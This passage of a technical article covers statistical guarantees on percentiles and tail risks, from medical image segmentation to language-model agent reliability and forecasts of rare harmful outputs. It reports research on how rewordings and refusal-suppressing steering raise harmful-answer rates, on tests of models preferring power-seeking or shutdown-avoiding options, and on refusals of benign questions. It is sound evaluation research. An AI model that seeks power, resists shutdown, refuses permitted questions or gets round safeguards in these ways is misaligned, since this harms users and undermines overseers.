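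The order-statistic bound from the first section applies only to a percentile that the engineer picks in advance. A bound on the whole percentile curve holds for all percentiles at once, and therefore also for the mean and the tail average, which are averages of percentiles. If a hospital set its target at the 90th percentile, a regulator could later check the 85th or the tail average using the same data and confidence level.

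### DKW and Berk-Jones in the tail

The DKW bound subtracts the same amount at every t, which makes it very weak in the tail. With 500 cases, its lower bound on F(t) can never exceed 0.945, so it gives no upper limit on the 95th percentile even if all 500 losses are tiny. By the no-exceedance formula, the same 500 cases could support a claim about the 99.4th percentile.

The uniform subtraction is larger than necessary in the tail, where sampling error is smaller. For a continuous loss, the true share of cases below the k-th smallest of n losses follows a beta distribution that depends only on k and n. With 500 cases, its standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points near the median and 0.4 near the 99th percentile.

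The Berk-Jones bound uses this by setting, for each order statistic, a value that the true share falls below with some small probability, the same for every k. It sets that probability so that all n bounds hold together with confidence 1 − δ. The margin is therefore wide in the middle of the curve and narrow at the top. Snell and colleagues also developed a truncated version that leaves out the smaller losses, which don't affect the high percentiles, and gives a tighter bound on the rest.

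### The cost of trying many thresholds

A threshold chosen from 500 may look good only because its bound is wrong, the same problem that arises when testing many candidate models. Snell and colleagues therefore divide δ by the number of thresholds (a Bonferroni correction), so each of the 500 bounds must hold with 99.99% confidence.

The table shows which of 500 sorted losses serves as the upper bound on the 90th percentile, at 95% confidence overall.

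| Method | One threshold | 500 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Order statistic | 462nd smallest | 474th smallest |
| DKW | 478th smallest | 498th smallest |

Suppose that at one threshold the 462nd smallest loss is 0.20, the 474th is 0.24, the 478th is 0.26 and the 498th is 0.70. If the limit is 0.25, the order-statistic bound meets it at 0.24 even after the correction for 500 thresholds, while the DKW bound is already too high at 0.26 without a correction. The Berk-Jones bound falls between the two because it covers the whole curve, as DKW does, but uses a narrower margin in the tail.

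The designer can avoid the correction if lowering the threshold never increases the loss on any case, as with the share of a polyp that is missed. Starting at the safest threshold, the designer raises it step by step and stops before the first one whose bound is over the limit. The true percentile at the chosen threshold can exceed the limit only if the bound fails at the point where the true percentile crosses the limit, so a single δ is enough.

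A loss that also counts false positives can rise or fall as the threshold changes. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) analyses the mean of such a loss. With m thresholds and n calibration cases, the mean can exceed its target by an amount of order √(ln m / n). Going from 10 to 1,000 thresholds triples ln m, so the designer needs three times as many calibration cases to keep the same margin.

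### What the guarantee was worth on photographs

Snell and colleagues tested their method on MS-COCO, a public collection of photographs labeled for 80 kinds of object. Their loss is the average of the share of present objects that the program missed and the share of absent kinds that it listed. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they used 500 photographs to choose among 500 thresholds and another 1,500 to measure the actual loss. The tail average covers the worst 10% of cases.

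| Bound | 90th percentile, guaranteed | 90th percentile, actual | Tail average, guaranteed | Tail average, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKW type (Kolmogorov-Smirnov) | 0.287 | 0.150 | 0.971 | 0.228 |
| Order statistics | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.454 | 0.208 |
| Berk-Jones | 0.179 | 0.134 | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Truncated Berk-Jones | – | – | 0.419 | 0.207 |

The order-statistic bound is the best for a single percentile, and the Berk-Jones bound, which covers the whole curve, is only slightly looser. Snell and colleagues also tried bounding the mean and converting the result with Markov's inequality. This guaranteed only that the 90th percentile was at most 0.968, which is almost uninformative for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

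The tail average is harder to bound. At 99.99% confidence, the DKW inequality subtracts 0.096, so it gives no information about the worst 9.6% of cases, and the bound uses the maximum loss of 1 for all of them. These cases make up nearly all of the worst 10%, which is why the guarantee is as high as 0.971.

Even the best guarantee is twice the actual tail average. Some of this excess is unavoidable for any method that bounds the curve. At 99.99% confidence, the largest of 500 losses bounds percentiles only up to the 98.2nd, so the bound must use a loss of 1 for the remaining 1.8% of cases, which make up 18% of the worst tenth.

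The Bonferroni correction for 500 thresholds adds to the excess because it allows for their bounds failing separately. Bounds for neighbouring thresholds tend to fail together, since those thresholds give almost the same output on most photographs. In 1,000 repetitions on MS-COCO, the guarantee on the tail average never failed, although a 95% confidence level permits 50 failures.

In the experiments, choosing the threshold with the best guarantee on the mean loss gave a weaker guarantee on the percentile. Snell and colleagues tested a program that assigns any of 28 emotions to Reddit comments. The threshold with the best guarantee on the mean had a guaranteed mean of 0.147 but a guaranteed percentile of 0.503. Choosing the threshold for the percentile instead lowered the guaranteed percentile to 0.230 and raised the guaranteed mean only to 0.178. On the photographs, the same change lowered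 the guaranteed 90th percentile only from 0.203 to 0.179.

### From a percentile to a tail average

A percentile does not measure how bad the cases beyond it are. Chen, Shen and colleagues prefer the tail average for this reason in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), and most of the work that followed Quantile Risk Control focuses on it.

Banking regulators have already made this change. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, says banks held too little capital to absorb their trading losses in the financial crisis. The old rule based that capital on a high percentile of the loss over ten days. The Basel Committee (2016) replaced the percentile with a tail average, called expected shortfall, to capture "tail risk". The level also fell from 99% to 97.5%, according to AnalystPrep's study guide *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book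 (FRTB)*. For Gaussian losses the two measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. For losses with a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, the new measure is 11% higher. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* also requires banks to calibrate the measure to the worst 12 months in a record going back to at least 2007.

A tail average, however, does not show how the losses are distributed within the tail. A tail average of 0.4 over the worst fifth of images could mean that the program misses 40% of the polyp in each of them, or that it misses the whole polyp in 8% of all images and nothing in the rest. A doctor would probably consider the second case more dangerous, so a designer may want a separate limit on complete misses.

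### Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control

Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, looked for a tighter bound. Instead of bounding the whole curve, they ask where the losses of the next m cases could fall relative to the n calibration losses. For one threshold, the method works as follows:

1. Sort the n calibration losses. They divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins.
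2. Consider all the ways in which m new losses could be spread over the bins. If all n + m losses are i.i.d., every ordering of them is equally likely, and it follows that every way of filling the bins is equally likely too, with probability m! n! / (m + n)!.
3. For each way, replace every new loss with the top value of its bin and compute the tail average or other measure of risk.
4. Take the 90th percentile of these results as the upper bound, for 90% confidence.

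The designer then chooses the threshold that gives the smallest output while keeping this bound within the limit.

Three calibration losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, with a maximum loss of 1, divide the range of losses into four bins. Two new losses can fall into these bins in ten ways. The larger one is in the lowest bin in one of the ten ways, the second bin in two, the third in three and the top bin in four. It is therefore at most 0.5 in six of the ten, so 0.5 is an upper bound with 60% confidence. Three calibration cases are too few for a useful bound with 90% confidence, because that bound would be 1, the maximum loss. With 200 calibration cases and 500 new ones, there are too many ways to list, so a computer draws a random sample.

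The proof is sound for a single percentile but has a gap for averages. The possible ways of filling the bins are equally likely only until the calibration losses are known. This does not matter for a percentile, because the order of these ways from lowest to highest risk is always the same. For an average, the order depends on the gaps between the calibration losses, which the proof does not account for. Suppose there are two calibration losses and two new ones, all drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the confidence level is 50%. The proof requires the mean of the two rounded-up losses to stay within the bound at least 50% of the time, but it does so only about 40% of the time. The bound on the actual losses may still be valid, because rounding up adds a margin, but the proof does not establish this.

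### Tests on polyps, photographs and comments

Shi and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: outlining polyps in 798 images from several public collections, labelling 2,000 MS-COCO photographs, and recognising emotions in 5,427 Reddit comments. The loss was the share of polyp pixels or correct labels that the program missed. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they drew 200 cases for calibration and 500 for testing. They aimed to keep the average loss over the worst 20% of cases at or below 0.4, with 90% confidence.

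The gap in the table is the average distance between the 0.4 limit and the tail average in the test. The last two columns give the share of repetitions in which the tail average stayed within the limit. The method of Chen and colleagues is the competing method that fell short of its stated confidence level.

| Task | Gap, truncated Berk-Jones | Gap, occupancy method | Reduction in output size | Within limit, occupancy method | Within limit, Chen and colleagues |
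|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 0.324 | 0.120 | 52% | 93.5% | 84.4% |
| Photographs | 0.325 | 0.082 | 51% | 95.9% | 84.1% |
| Comments | 0.336 | 0.139 | 51% | 92.5% | 84.4% |

With Berk-Jones, the tail average was within the limit in every repetition, but the program achieved this by attaching about twice as many labels as it did with the occupancy method. The average photograph's labels rose from 3.3 to 6.8, and the average comment's rose from 5.4 of the 28 emotions to 11.1, which is too many to be of much use.

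The occupancy method's smaller gap means that designers get roughly what they asked for, not that the program is safer. A designer who asked for a tail average of 0.4 and used Berk-Jones got about 0.08, so the program missed much less than the designer had allowed. Someone who wants a tail average of 0.08 can set the limit there and knowingly accept the larger outputs.

Shi and colleagues also controlled the average of the 85th to 95th percentiles. On the photographs, the gap fell from 0.309 with a Berk-Jones bound to 0.066. On the comments, it fell only from 0.398 to 0.254. The loss on a comment with one or two correct emotions can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so these percentiles change in large jumps as the threshold moves and may be impossible to bring close to 0.4.

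The method of Chen and colleagues estimates the tail average directly from the sorted losses and adds a margin based on the normal distribution:

estimate + z × (standard deviation) / √n,

where z is 1.28 for 90% confidence. This is tighter than Berk-Jones because it covers only the measure that the designer chose. However, the normal approximation is exact only as n grows without limit. In their own test, on toxic text from a language model, Chen and colleagues had 6,000 calibration prompts, and the method worked well. With 200 cases, the worst fifth contains only 40.

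The comparison is also a little unfair to this method. Its margin allows for sampling error in the calibration set, and its guarantee limits the tail average of the whole population. But Shi and colleagues checked the tail average of 500 test cases, which has its own sampling error. Under a normal approximation, a method whose limit held for the population exactly 90% of the time would pass this test only about 86% of the time. Most of the shortfall from 90% to 84% therefore comes from testing the limit on a sample rather than the whole population.

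The occupancy guarantee applies to the next 500 cases, but a hospital may run the program on many thousands. Shi and colleagues describe a version for an unlimited number of new cases. For a single percentile, this version gives the same result as the order-statistic bound in the first section.

### Training a model for the target

All of these methods adjust the threshold of a finished model. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, train the model and choose the threshold together. They build on conformal risk control, which keeps the mean loss below a target α by choosing a threshold for which

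(L₁ + … + Lₙ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

L₁ to Lₙ are the calibration losses at that threshold, and B is the largest possible loss. The formula adds one imaginary case with loss B. With 200 cases, a maximum loss of 1 and a target of 0.1, the mean calibration loss must be at most 0.0955. Like the merged version of the nuclear criterion, the guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as new cases, so it has no separate confidence level. It also requires the loss to move in only one direction as the threshold rises.

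To control a tail average in the same way, Yeh and colleagues use the fact that the tail average at p is the smallest value, over all t, of

t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / (1 − p),

where E denotes the mean over cases. For any fixed t, this expression is at least as large as the tail average, so keeping it below α is enough. The designer chooses t on separate data, replaces each loss L with t + max(L − t, 0)/(1 − p), and applies conformal risk control to the new losses.

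With 200 calibration cases and t = 0.2, the imaginary worst case adds 0.04 to the average loss over the worst 10% of cases and 0.40 over the worst 1%. It adds 0.005 when the designer controls the mean.

During training, Yeh and colleagues split each small batch of data in two. They use one half to find the threshold that meets the target and the other to measure a quantity they want to reduce, such as the share of healthy pixels the program marks at that threshold. They then adjust the network to reduce this quantity, accounting for how each adjustment would move the threshold. After training, they set the final threshold using a fresh calibration set, so the guarantee does not depend on how well the training went.

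The polyp experiment controlled the mean miss rate rather than the tail average. With a target of 1% and no special training, the program marked as many as 80% of healthy pixels as polyp. Training for the target reduced false positives by 23% to 42% on average, and the miss rate stayed within its limit.

One experiment applied tail-average control to a battery that stores electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. A network predicts the next day's prices, and a single parameter scales all the trades. Compared with adjusting the parameter after ordinary training, the new method raised average profit by 7.2% to 22.6% at the same limits on tail losses. Training for profit without regard to the limit brought no improvement.

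The battery guarantee depends on an assumed maximum loss, which Yeh and colleagues set at 100 because no loss in their training and validation data was larger. An extreme price spike could still cause a larger one. Some such assumption is necessary, because a finite sample alone cannot put an upper bound on a tail average (see the first section). The polyp loss has a natural maximum, because a program cannot miss more than the whole polyp.

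### Meeting the target with useless outputs

A guarantee on one kind of error is meaningful only alongside a measure of how useful the output is. Shi and colleagues point out that a program that marks every pixel never misses any part of a tumour, so it meets any limit on misses. A battery that never trades cannot lose money on a trade. Chen and colleagues note that a language model can meet any limit on toxicity by refusing to answer.

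One remedy is a loss that counts both kinds of error, like the one Snell and colleagues used on photographs. A program that lists all 80 kinds of object has a loss of 0.5 on every photograph, far above the 90th percentile of 0.13 that the method achieved. A designer could instead set a second target, such as marking no more than 5% of healthy pixels in 90% of images. If a given model cannot meet both targets, the designer would have to improve it and could no longer hide the problem by lowering the threshold.

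### Patients unlike the average

The guarantee covers the population as a whole, so the failures it permits may all fall on one group. The tail average has an advantage over a single percentile here. Snell and colleagues cite work that treats the tail average as a measure of fairness, because it equals the highest mean loss in any subgroup of a given size. If the tail average over the worst fifth is at most 0.4, every group that makes up at least a fifth of patients has a mean loss of at most 0.4, even if no one has identified it.

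Smaller groups have less protection. The mean loss for a group that makes up a share s of patients can be as high as 0.08/s, up to the maximum of 1. A group containing 10% of patients could have a mean loss of 0.8, and the program could miss every polyp in a group containing 8%. If flat polyps are rare and hard to see, a program could miss all of them and still meet the target.

Snell and colleagues computed separate bounds for two groups in a public dataset on nursery-school admissions, divided by the family's financial situation, with 500 validation cases for each group. A rare group is harder to protect because it supplies few cases. In a calibration set of 200 images, a type of polyp that appears in 5% of images would appear about ten times. If none of those ten cases exceeds the loss limit, the designer can claim with 90% confidence that the 79th percentile of the loss for that type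 is within the limit. The same claim about the 90th percentile requires 22 cases with none over the limit, or about 440 randomly chosen images. The designer also has to know which groups matter and record which cases belong to them.

All the methods in this section assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, and Shi and colleagues leave changes in the distribution to future work. Their tests could not reveal this weakness because they drew the calibration and test images at random from the same pool. The 93.5% success rate on polyps is therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform at a hospital with a different endoscope or different patients. If a program misses the whole polyp in 8% of images and nothing in the rest, its tail average of 0.4 would double at a hospital where such polyps are twice as common.

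A designer could borrow from the banking rule and calibrate on the most difficult hospital in the data instead of the average one. The threshold would then be lower than most hospitals need, so their doctors would see more false positives. Even this would not protect a hospital more difficult than any in the data.

### Percentiles across training runs

A percentile can also describe how much a model's accuracy varies when developers retrain it. For *Beyond Point Estimates*, Lehmann and Paromau (2026) trained image classifiers and regression models up to 1,000 times in each of 42 experiments, using about 19,000 hours of processor time. They varied one source of randomness at a time, such as the initial weights or the split between training and test data. They then drew small samples from these runs to see how well a developer with less computing power could estimate the percentiles.

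They found that 15 to 25 runs were enough for useful confidence intervals for percentiles between about the 10th and 90th. At 90% confidence, an exact two-sided interval requires at least 22 runs for the 10th percentile and at least 230 for the 1st.

In one experiment, they trained a network to recognise characters from *The Simpsons*. The mean accuracy was 87.4% when they varied the search for good training settings, and 87.2% when they varied the random alterations to the training images. The 10th percentiles differed more, with confidence intervals of 87.0% to 87.3% and 86.0% to 86.8%. The second source of randomness more often produced a poor network, which a developer who compared only the means would hardly have noticed.

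These percentiles do not limit the loss on individual cases. If 25 retrained networks all have an accuracy of about 87%, the 10th percentile of accuracy is close to the mean and training looks reliable, but all 25 networks may fail on the same 13% of images. A developer has to look at the losses on a network's worst images to find out how badly it does on them, and retraining the network more often does not add new images.

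## Language models: repeated success and rare harmful outputs

A language model picks its words partly at random, so unlike most image classifiers, it can answer a request correctly once and get it wrong the next time. A company that lets a model issue refunds without supervision needs it to handle the same routine request correctly every time. A company whose model answers a billion requests a day must also consider the few requests most likely to produce a harmful output. Developers can measure reliability on one request by repeating it, but no test is large enough to contain the worst of a billion requests, so researchers extrapolate from smaller tests.

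### Success on every attempt

Suppose each attempt a model makes at a request succeeds independently with probability s. The chance that all k attempts succeed is sᵏ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. If s is 90%, eight attempts all succeed only 43% of the time, while at least one succeeds 99.999999% of the time.

Success on at least one attempt is a sensible measure when something can pick out the right answer, as automatic tests can for a computer program. When every answer takes effect immediately, every attempt must succeed. For a 95% chance of getting eight in a row right, the model must succeed on 99.4% of single attempts, and for 1,000 in a row, 99.995%.

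As with the classifiers in the first section, average accuracy does not show whether a model fails on the same tasks every time or occasionally on any task. Suppose one model always solves 90% of tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt. The first model succeeds on all eight of eight attempts for 90% of tasks, and the second for only 43%. The first is also easier to use safely, because a company can find the tasks it fails and give them to someone else.

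To estimate these chances, a tester runs each task n times and counts the c successes. The estimated chance that all k attempts succeed is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. The estimated chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). With five successes in six runs, the estimated chance of four successes in a row is 5/15, or 33%. Raising the observed success rate of 5/6 to the fourth power gives 48%, but this method overestimates the chance on average.

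### Twelve measures for agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by browsing the web or changing a booking. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve web research and files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service at an airline. They kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

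They ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random. From the results they computed twelve measures:

| Property | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; same use of time and money |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail, when data formats change and when instructions are reworded |
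| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate; whether it separates successes from failures; a score combining both |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no rule violation; severity of the violations |

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. It equals 1 for a task the agent always solves or always fails, and 0 for one it solves half the time. An agent that fails every task therefore scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure this way to separate reliability from accuracy. With five runs per task, the score is slightly too high. A task with a true success rate of 50% gets 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs can never split evenly and often split four to one.

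Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, perhaps because GAIA's open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways. Agents' stated confidence came to match their success rates better, but on GAIA it did not become a better predictor of which tasks they would fail. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many still performed worse when instructions were reworded.

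Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Part of this variation is harmless. An agent that reaches the right refund through different steps on two runs scores lower on consistency, but the customer sees no difference, although an auditor who has to check the steps might care.

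They left safety out of the overall score because averaging could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. But their safety score is also an average. It equals 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the mean severity. An agent that commits a severe violation (weight 1) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation (weight 0.25) in 4%. For τ-bench, they also report counts of violations by severity, which are more informative.

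Princeton University's public dashboard, *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, recommends that organisations set minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before they deploy an agent. Its benchmarks are too small to support a strict threshold. Even if an agent committed no severe violation in any run of the 26 airline tasks, the results would show only that, with 95% confidence, fewer than 11% of such tasks lead to one, assuming that runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome.

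The results may also overstate the agents' consistency. The researchers turned off random word choice where the software allowed it, so the remaining variation came from sources such as hardware rounding and server load. A company that uses a more random setting to get better answers would probably see less consistency.

### Sixteen correct answers in a row

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test that applies the all-attempts standard to easy questions (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants that have, for example, changed names or a different picture.

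A model passes a family of four questions only if it answers each question correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers. The researchers ran each question six times and combined the results with the formula above. The table lists five of the 18 models. The last column shows the pass rate that the single-attempt rate would imply if all 16 answers were independent and equally likely to be right.

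| Model | Single attempt | At least one of 16 | All 16 | All 16 if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The models did much better than the figures in the last column because their failures cluster on certain questions. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall from 100% came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the other half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Taking the majority of several answers helps only with the occasional errors. GPT-6.2 Astra would gain almost nothing from it, because it answered 97.9% of questions correctly on at least one of four attempts and 97.5% on all four.

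A model that failed one question usually answered its variants correctly. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the question families with any failure had exactly one failed question. Different models often failed the same one. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined. Testing a single version of each question many times would therefore miss many of the failures.

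About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Giving a model more time to reason helped mainly with text and symbols. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its all-16 score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following families, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

The definition of failure also affects the scores. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of attempts, and counting those refusals as failures lowered its score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues count them because no question gives a reason to refuse, whereas in a test of harmful requests a refusal would usually be a success.

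These scores do not reflect performance on everyday questions, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it, and they selected the variants in a similar way. An error in the answer key also lowers even a perfect model's score, by up to 0.7 points for each affected family. When the researchers had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers marked wrong, it flagged about 3% as possibly right.

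The test also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Four people tried each original question, and the researchers kept only the questions that at least three of them solved. People answered the remaining questions correctly 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. If human errors were independent, a person would give 16 correct answers in a row about 21% of the time, but nobody measured this. The people also had no calculators, and their errors were presumably slips that they would often correct on a second look.

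Some critics argue that reliability needs no separate measure because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only near perfect accuracy. DeepMind's results give the critics some support, since the 18 models rank in the same order by single-attempt accuracy as by the all-16 score, apart from two neighbouring pairs and a tie. A buyer could therefore use either measure to find the best model, but needs the all-16 score to decide whether that model is good enough.

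As in the braking tests, however, a few runs without a failure support only a weak claim. If a model answers a question correctly six times out of six, we can be 95% confident only that it succeeds on that question at least 61% of the time.

### Forecasting the worst query

Harmful outputs pose a different statistical problem, because a developer may see none during testing. Without extrapolation, a developer would need to run about 300,000 queries without seeing a behaviour to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one query in 100,000 triggers it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such behaviour using 100 to 1,000 queries.

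A query that produced a safe answer may still have had some chance of producing a harmful one. This chance is called the query's elicitation probability. A developer can estimate it by running the same query many times, or calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. For n = 100,000, it is the 99.999th percentile.

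The method estimates Q(n) for an n far larger than the test:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share S of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
4. Set S = 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Convert it back with Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

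The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under broad conditions, the maximum of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions, whatever distribution the values came from. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the logarithm of S falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The formulas then combine into

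−ln Q(n) = C × n^(1/a),

where C is a constant and a is negative. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −ln Q by the same factor.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. If this ratio holds, it shrinks to 2.67 for the top 0.01% and 1.78 for the top 0.001%. The forecast is therefore that one query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, although a test of the original 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have found no harmful outputs.

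The total risk across a deployment is larger than the risk from its worst query, because the smaller probabilities of many other queries add up. In this example, about 10% of deployments with 100,000 queries would produce at least one harmful answer.

Q(n) is also a poor safety limit for a deployment of n queries. Even if the developer knew it exactly, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one query would exceed it, since 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ is close to 0.63. A limit that all n queries stay below with 95% probability is roughly Q(20n), which in the example is about 9% instead of 1.7%.

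The line is also uncertain because it is fitted to only ten points. A sampling error of 30% in the exponent 1/a would not be unusual, and it would move the forecast from 1.7% to anywhere between 0.5% and 4%. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work, so their method gives a best guess without a confidence level.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, another model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, asking how to make it. To save computing time, the researchers mostly used the probability that the tested model would give one specific harmful sentence. They forecast the worst case from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared the forecast with the true worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

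They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all test queries and uses the curve to estimate the tail. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the estimate is off by a factor of ten. "Frequency" is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.

| Forecast | Extreme value method | Log-normal baseline |
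|---|---|---|
| Worst query's probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Frequency, from 100 queries | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| Frequency, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of any harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50, and 2.4 to a factor of 250. The baseline does worse because the many ordinary queries determine its curve, as ordinary driving determined the Gaussian tubes around cars. It also underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

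Some forecasts missed by much more than the average error. The extreme value forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 powers of ten covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. Larger tests gave better forecasts. When 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

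The probability of one fixed sentence is a crude measure of harm because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked for a keyword. Their predictions for the worst query were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten. In 75% of cases, they also correctly predicted whether that query would produce the keyword more than half the time.

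The researchers then tested requests with no harmful intent. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of background instructions, such as instructions to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option would increase its power or prevent its shutdown. The method and the baseline were each used to forecast how many sets of instructions would make the model prefer that option. The method was off by 1.05 powers of ten and the baseline by 4.10. The researchers caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behavior in a more open-ended setting.

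### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

The forecasts need an elicitation probability for every test query, and estimating it by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute when harmful answers are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

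To avoid drawing 10,000 answers per request, they use importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They make an altered copy of the model that misbehaves often, sample from the copy, and then correct for the difference. To alter it, they add a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal signals that makes it less inclined to refuse. The estimate from k answers x₁ to xₖ is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

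where h is 1 if an automated judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of that answer under the original model, and q is its probability under the altered one.

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times and the altered copy answers it harmfully 20% of the time. If the copy makes every harmful answer 2,000 times as likely, each one gets a weight of 1/2,000 in the estimate. About 100 of 500 answers from the copy would be harmful, so the estimated rate for the original model would be 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original model would include a harmful one only about 5% of the time.

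In this ideal case, the 500 answers are as informative as more than a million ordinary ones. In practice, the ratio p/q differs greatly between answers, so a few answers with large weights can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduced this problem by blending the altered model with the original, or by switching to the original after the first few words. These refinements required 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

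The method can still underestimate the probability of a harmful answer. If the original model misbehaves in a way that the altered copy rarely does, a limited sample will probably miss it. Ordinary sampling cannot rule this out when the probabilities are very small. One harmful answer in 10,000 samples is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any rate between about one in 400,000 and one in 1,800. Some of the published estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4, are far too small to confirm by ordinary sampling.

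Rewording a request made a large difference to the probability of a harmful answer, even when the rewording was not meant to defeat the safeguards. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst rewording. A low estimate for one phrasing is therefore weak evidence about the risk from users who ask for the same thing in other words.

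They used the resulting 7,725 queries to test a forecast. They assigned 30% at random to an evaluation set and treated the rest as unseen queries from deployment. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a probability of at most τ, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

The forecasts closely matched the unseen queries at different values of τ.

This was an easier test than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves. The unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, so the test required little extrapolation. If the researchers assigned each rewording separately, as their description suggests, almost every request had versions in both sets. The chance that all 25 versions of a request landed in the unseen set would be about one in 7,500. The result shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of familiar requests, but not whether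 it can predict the risk of new requests.

### Changing users and searching attackers

Both forecasting methods assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues studied changes only in the number of queries, not in their distribution. They hope that past usage or a small trial release will be representative. Angell and colleagues measured the effect of rewording but otherwise used fixed sets of requests, and they suggest modelling ordinary users in future work.

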